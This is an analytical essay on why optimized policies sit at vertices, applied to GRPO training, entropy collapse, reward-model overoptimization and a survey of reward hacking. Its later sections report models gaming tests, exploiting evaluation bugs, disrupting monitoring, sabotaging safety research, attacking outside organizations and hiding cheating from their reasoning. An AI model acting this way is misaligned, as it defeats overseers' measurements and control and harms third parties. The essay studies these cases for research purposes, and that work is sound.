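A limit on some average can mean that no deterministic policy is optimal. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for taking a shortcut, 6 for taking the main road and nothing for staying in the depot. The shortcut damages 2 percent of parcels, and the other two options damage none. The robot's owner allows average damage of at most 0.5 percent.

Always taking the main road is the best deterministic policy within the limit, and it earns 6 points. But if the robot takes the shortcut a quarter of the time at random, it damages 0.5 percent of parcels, exactly the limit, and earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points. The limit cuts the shortcut's corner off the triangle of policies in a straight line, leaving two new corners partway along the sides. This mixed policy is at one of them. The vertex theorem still holds for the smaller shape, but not all of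 its vertices are deterministic policies.

The counting argument from the brewery shows that, without extra limits, a vertex uses at most one action in each state, and that each extra limit on an average allows one more action in total. A robot with a thousand states and one damage limit therefore never needs to randomize in more than one state. It also uses its whole damage allowance, just as the brewer uses all the hops.

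### When many answers are right

Much recent training of reasoning models uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work that treats mathematical reasoning as a tree-shaped Markov decision process with a reward only at the end.

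Most problems have many acceptable solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that expected reward is just the probability of giving a right answer, so every policy that gives only right answers is optimal, whether it always repeats one solution or chooses evenly among a thousand. The optimal policies form a whole face of the polytope, and reward alone doesn't favor the corners of that face over its middle.

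When several answers are equally right, a KL penalty favors keeping a variety of them. All right answers have the same reward, so the formula for the optimal policy multiplies their base probabilities by the same factor. If the base policy gives three right answers with probabilities of 6, 3 and 1 percent and is otherwise wrong, a very small β raises these to about 60, 30 and 10 percent. With or without the penalty, the objective doesn't favor settling on a single right answer.

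Models lose variety anyway because of how training works. A common algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Lochab and colleagues show that a right answer that is already common is sampled more often and so reinforced more. The expected growth in the log of the ratio between two right answers' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities, so it is three times as fast at 80 and 20 percent as at 60 and 40. A right answer with a probability of 1 percent has only about an 8 percent chance of appearing in a group of eight, and it gets no reinforcement from groups where it doesn't appear.

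An experiment with a small artificial policy confirmed this. The policy had three correct outputs and no KL penalty, and its probabilities could be tracked exactly. It concentrated on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, chance differences in the first samples determined which one it concentrated on. The algorithm does limit this amplification, because when every answer in a group is correct, none scores above the group's average, so that group doesn't change the policy.

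When many policies score equally well, the training procedure determines which one the developer gets, just as the software determined which solution the brewer got in the tied problem. GRPO with small samples tends toward a corner, as simplex did, although it never compares corners. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency to the expected-return objective itself and says that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure. That explanation fits tasks in which one answer scores higher than the rest, but in pass/fail tasks the expected return is the same however the policy divides its probability among the passing answers.

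Variety among right answers has practical value. Lochab and colleagues prove that if an unknown subset of the right answers later stops working, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all of them does best in the worst case. Their modified algorithm penalizes uneven probabilities among right answers. On one competition mathematics test, it raised the chance of finding at least one right answer in 64 tries by up to 10 percentage points.

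### How close trained models come to a corner

Researchers usually measure concentration by the average entropy per token. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with no KL penalty. Entropy fell to near zero. On average, 73 percent of the drop and 76 percent of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

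Smaller reports also show entropy falling during training. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), the entropy of a model trained without a KL penalty to write database queries fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in 40 steps. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy with a formula in which entropy drops when likely tokens also earn above-average reward. Reinforcing a rare but good token raises entropy, as in the three-answer example. Their models already tended to favor good tokens, so entropy fell. *ENVS* (2026), which studies agents that operate computers, is therefore too sweeping when it claims that such training can't increase entropy without an explicit bonus for it.

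Whether high reward requires this fall in entropy is a separate question. Cui and colleagues could predict a model's performance from its entropy with a simple curve, and they describe training as trading entropy for performance, though they caution that other researchers have seen different patterns. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) changed the training recipe for one 7-billion-parameter model, again without a KL penalty. The table shows the results on five sets of mathematics problems.

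| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy | At least one of 64 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO with a looser cap on increases | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| GRPO with an adjustable entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

GRPO normally caps how much a single round of updates can raise a token's probability. Loosening the cap lets rare tokens gain more, which was enough to make entropy rise instead of fall. The trained models' final entropies differ by a factor of 30, but their accuracies are within 1.5 percentage points of each other. We would expect this if many policies, some near corners and some not, perform about equally well. It also shows that the trade of entropy for accuracy that Cui and colleagues describe depends on the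 training recipe.

An entropy of 0.018 nats per token is very low, equal to that of a choice between two tokens when one has a probability of about 99.7 percent. But over 1,000 tokens it adds up to about 18 nats, equivalent to an even choice among some 60 million answers. Many of these will be rewordings of the same solution, so the figure overstates the real variety. Still, even the most concentrated model in the table is a long way from a corner for a complete answer, although it is close to one for a typical token.

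Concentration also made the model overconfident. Jin and colleagues found that training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them, especially when entropy was lower. A policy can therefore be close to a vertex that isn't the optimal one.

Huang and colleagues report a more dramatic failure, in which accuracy climbed and then abruptly collapsed during long runs with models from two families. This happened under five training recipes, two of which penalized moving away from the base policy. They attribute the collapse to training that concentrates on a single strategy per problem until too few usable strategies remain. Their proof depends on specific assumptions about step sizes and answer lengths, but the collapse itself is informative because a maximizer that had found the best vertex would not lose accuracy by staying there.

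A small KL penalty can help without changing the theoretical optimum much. *ReToolSQL* reports a repeat run with β = 0.005, cut to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80. With pass/fail rewards, the optimal policy at β = 0.005 would still multiply the odds of a right answer by e²⁰⁰, so the penalty barely restrains it. Yet entropy fell more slowly than in the original run, and accuracy kept improving for longer. The penalty seems to have worked by changing the path of training while the model still had alternatives to explore. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that another common remedy, sampling more randomly, only postpones the loss of entropy.

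Penalties can also fail because the model is too simple to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained tiny models that chose each token by looking only at the previous one, with pass/fail rewards and β = 0.02. They produced valid outputs 99.6 percent of the time, but their average entropy fell to 0.23, with large differences between runs. Another model of the same type came much closer to the intended spread of outputs, but only 43 percent of its outputs were valid. Under the KL formula, a policy can be both varied and almost always valid, but these models apparently could not achieve both.

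### Weights, policies and outcomes

Training changes a network's weights, the weights determine a policy, and the policy leads to outcomes in the world. The vertex theorem is about policies, and applying it to weights or outcomes is misleading.

A model's weights can take almost any values, so they aren't confined to a polytope, and expected reward is not a linear function of them. Training starts from the base model's weights and changes them in very small steps, so the final weights depend on the starting ones. Language models also compute probabilities with softmax, which never gives exactly zero for finite scores, so training can move them toward a vertex of the policy polytope but can't put them on it.

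Answers also share weights, so raising one answer's probability changes others. Huang and colleagues estimated these side effects for correct answers to math problems. Reinforcing one solution greatly raised the probability of others that used the same method, but barely changed or even lowered the probability of those that used a different method. In the triangle of policies, by contrast, an agent can move toward any corner without such side effects. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly the steepest path through the polytope, but they tested this only in small problems without neural networks, so for large models it is just a plausible assumption.

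Outcomes form a polytope if we look only at averages. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) shows that a linear map takes the frequencies of states and actions to the expected totals of the features we care about. Each extreme point of the resulting polytope can be reached by a deterministic policy. But many vertices of the original polytope of frequencies land in the interior of the new one, because the map reduces a huge number of dimensions to a few.

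Suppose each of the brewer's possible actions is a whole production plan. Always brewing 15 barrels of ale and 15 of beer is a deterministic policy, so it is a vertex of the set of policies. But the plan itself is well inside the brewery's polygon and leaves some of every ingredient unused. Conversely, the solver that picked at random between the corner plans (26, 14) and (12, 28) had a randomized policy, which is not a vertex, even though every plan it picked was a corner.

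## What stronger optimization has produced in practice

We can't work out from geometry alone whether optimizing an AI system harder produces stranger and worse results, because that depends on the system's options and on how its developers built the score. Language models are a good test because their options are far from forming a polygon. Joining half of one answer to half of another rarely makes an answer. Since 2022, researchers have measured what happens when they optimize these models against an imperfect score. They have also collected many recent cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score by means its designers did not intend.

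For each finding, we can ask whether the behavior grew with optimization pressure, whether it was rare under the base policy, and whether an omitted variable went to an extreme. The vertex picture predicts that the answer to all three questions is yes. A weaker claim, that strong optimization finds atypical solutions people don't want, predicts nothing about omitted variables.

### A true score that rises and then falls

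Measuring true quality is expensive because people have to compare many answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human judges to compare pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

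The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n selection: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

α and β depend on the proxy and the method. A larger β makes the decline start sooner. The second formula fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted new results well for up to 60,000.

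The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 standard deviations above the start, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and reaching it takes about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples, so nobody would get that far by selection alone. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much farther because each step starts from where the last one ended.

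Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the example, halving β to 0.1 doubles the peak gain to 2.5 and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 25 nats. Enlarging the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes of language model.

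So the harm grew with optimization pressure, and the best of 60,000 answers is rare by definition. It is harder to tell whether an omitted variable went to an extreme, because the experiment recorded total scores and not the properties of the answers. If the errors had only been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

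They also note that their curves closely resemble those from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations, in which omitted attributes fall to their minimum values. The resemblance is weak evidence for the same mechanism, since the earlier agent with three policies showed the same rise and fall without any attributes.

### How far a given amount of data can take a model

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

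They also derived an upper limit on the true gain, for answers whose true scores are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is a possible answer to the new prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of 2M normally distributed scores is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average, so no optimization method can gain more than that from the data.

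With p = 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises this ceiling by about 37 percent, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimization can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxies, ln M fit almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth was slow either way. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the comparisons. They tested best-of-n and the KL-penalty formula on a pool of sampled answers and did not train a policy. Aouad and colleagues also cite work that found the rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

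### Gaming the task

On tasks that a program can check, such as writing software that passes tests, a model can score well by *special-casing*, which means giving the expected output for the tests without solving the general problem.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which an unintended action scores well. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota on the last day of the quarter only by recording an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of open models, each before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the model gamed its tasks more often after this training, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the training was on code.

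This is good evidence that the behavior grows with training, though some of the increase may come from greater skill, because some earlier models struggled to get through the data-entry task and so had no chance to cheat on it.

But the behavior was not rare to begin with. A 170 percent increase multiplies a rate by 2.7, so even in that pair the earlier model gamed its tasks more than a third as often as the later one. Even weak selection could produce an increase that large. If gaming always gets the top score, keeping the best of three attempts raises a gaming rate of 10 percent to 27 percent.

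Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. Two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

Some finished models game certain tasks most of the time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for MIRI, reproduces results published in June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. With the original instructions, OpenAI's o3 hacked one task in 80 percent of attempts. The rate was also 80 percent when the instructions added "Please do not cheat," 95 percent when they asked for only the methods the designer probably intended, and 70 percent when they said the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease. Every rate is a multiple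 of 5 percent, which would fit 20 attempts per wording, so the differences may be noise. The high rates suggest that the model was not simply misunderstanding what people wanted, but they don't show how often it would have cheated with less training.

Højmark and colleagues gave o3 conflicting beliefs about what the user wanted and what the grader would reward. Rogero reports that as training progressed, o3 increasingly chose what it believed the grader would reward.

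### When cheating distorts the measurement

A model's *50 percent time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) tried to estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and used forbidden strategies so often that the estimate depended mainly on how METR counted those attempts.

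| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Looking only at the score would have given the model a horizon about 24 times as long as counting cheating as failure, which is a large gap between a proxy and what it is supposed to measure.

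The evaluators detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model they had tested with the same agent software. This compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of optimization pressure. The evaluators also think the wording of the tasks affects how often a model cheats.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so open, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A much lower detected rate in later models would be no easier to interpret, because the models may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. Anyone plotting reward hacking against training needs a way to tell these apart.

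### Effects outside the original task

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model had learned to reward hack in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. According to Rogero, the model also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

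The vertex picture doesn't explain this well. Using up the hens' corn earned the brewer money, but sabotaging safety research earns nothing on a coding test. The spread looks more like a side effect of the network's shared weights. The best remedy Anthropic found points the same way. During training, the developers told the model that reward hacking was acceptable. Hacking still earned reward, but the other bad behavior became less common. In a linear program, the score and the constraints determine which plans are best, and no change in the instructions could have such an effect. (Researchers don't yet understand why the remedy works, and others have found gaps in it.)

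The most serious case in Rogero's survey happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on a test. For more than two months before that, OpenAI's models had been misusing an internal system without the company's knowledge. Rogero argues that training during this period reinforced the models' habit of working together to find exploits.

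*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a more controlled test of that idea. The researchers trained a model to reward hack, then placed it in simulated versions of recent incidents. It took part in unauthorized attacks in all of them, while the version without this training never did. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such attacks. Because they taught the model to hack deliberately, the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would have the same result.

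### Which cases end at a corner

Some older and sillier cases fit the vertex picture better. Rogero mentions a boat in a racing game that learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. He also recounts how OpenAI's models came to mention goblins too often in 2026. A reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures. The trained models mentioned them more, and OpenAI used some of those outputs to train further models.

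| Case | Grew with optimization? | Rare beforehand? | Omitted variable at an extreme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat that circles | Yes | Probably | Yes, progress along the course |
| Answers chosen by a proxy reward model | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Mentions of goblins | Yes | Probably | Rose, with no sign of reaching a limit |
| Gaming after reasoning training | Yes | No | None obvious |
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Unknown | None obvious |
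| Attacks after training to reward hack | Yes | Yes | None obvious |

The boat-racing example is the clearest match to the analogy. The score didn't count progress along the course, and circling used up the time the boat needed for racing. Very long answers are the next closest match if a model keeps adding text until something stops it, but Gao and colleagues mention them only briefly.

Special-casing a test is atypical of good programming and isn't what the developers want, but it doesn't obviously push any variable to an extreme value. The share of untested inputs that the program handles correctly may be close to zero, but this counts as evidence only if someone chose that variable before looking at the result, since any failure looks extreme if we invent a variable for it afterwards. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the weaker claim at best. The gaming that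 Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured doesn't fully support even that claim, because the earlier models already did it.

### Improvements, repairs and harmless cheating

Moderate optimization usually helps. The gold score rose before it fell in the reward-model experiments, and the reasoning models in the entropy studies roughly doubled their accuracy in math.

Most of the recorded cases also did little damage outside a test. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems. As Rogero reports, the auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful fixes came from finding a known solution. Finding known solutions invalidates a benchmark, but a programmer who looked up a published fix at work might well be doing the right thing. The research group Transluce found high rates of overstated success and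 weakened review in real coding sessions. It rated nearly 2 percent as severe, which still adds up to many severe cases over enough sessions.

Changing the reward often works. Larger proxies and more data both raised the peak true score. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a fresh proxy for each, would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same in every round. They did not test that assumption. For tasks with automatic checks, Rogero finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce reward hacking.

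Repairs can also fail the way Dantzig's did. When the developers of a Qwen coding model blocked one way of finding answers, the model tried others. If developers penalize a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it may keep cheating but stop mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero's survey cites two that found they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and one that found the opposite. Capability is a poor proxy for optimization pressure here, because a model that can solve a problem honestly has less to gain from cheating. Another study in the survey found that some models that behave well on standard tasks cheat on harder versions.

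### What a decisive experiment would vary

A better test would train copies of one model for different lengths of time on the same tasks. The researchers would choose the omitted variables and write down their limits before training began. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tracked quantities with known targets in their control tasks, but they tested finished models and did not vary the training.

Suppose a model is trained to write programs that run as fast as possible. A program can use anywhere from almost no memory to 16 gigabytes, and memory use doesn't count toward the score. In one set of tasks, storing more intermediate results can make a program faster. In another, extra memory doesn't help. If the vertex picture is right, memory use will climb toward 16 gigabytes in the first set as training continues, but not in the second. If the programs instead become stranger and less useful while memory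 use settles at moderate levels in both sets, the results would support only the weaker claim.

The researchers could then add a second goal, such as accuracy, and compare a linear score with one that has diminishing returns. Diminishing returns should keep speed and accuracy in balance but leave memory use high. Penalizing memory use in the score should reduce it. If memory use stays high, the model was probably not trading memory for speed and may only have been repeating a habit.

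Every task should have a version that the model can solve honestly and one that it can't, to separate the effect of training from the effect of being stuck. The experiment should also compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection at equal proxy scores. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods use KL divergence at very different rates, but their gold scores are much more alike when the proxy scores match. If memory reached its limit under reinforcement learning but not under selection at the same proxy score, the cause would be the training method and not the score alone.
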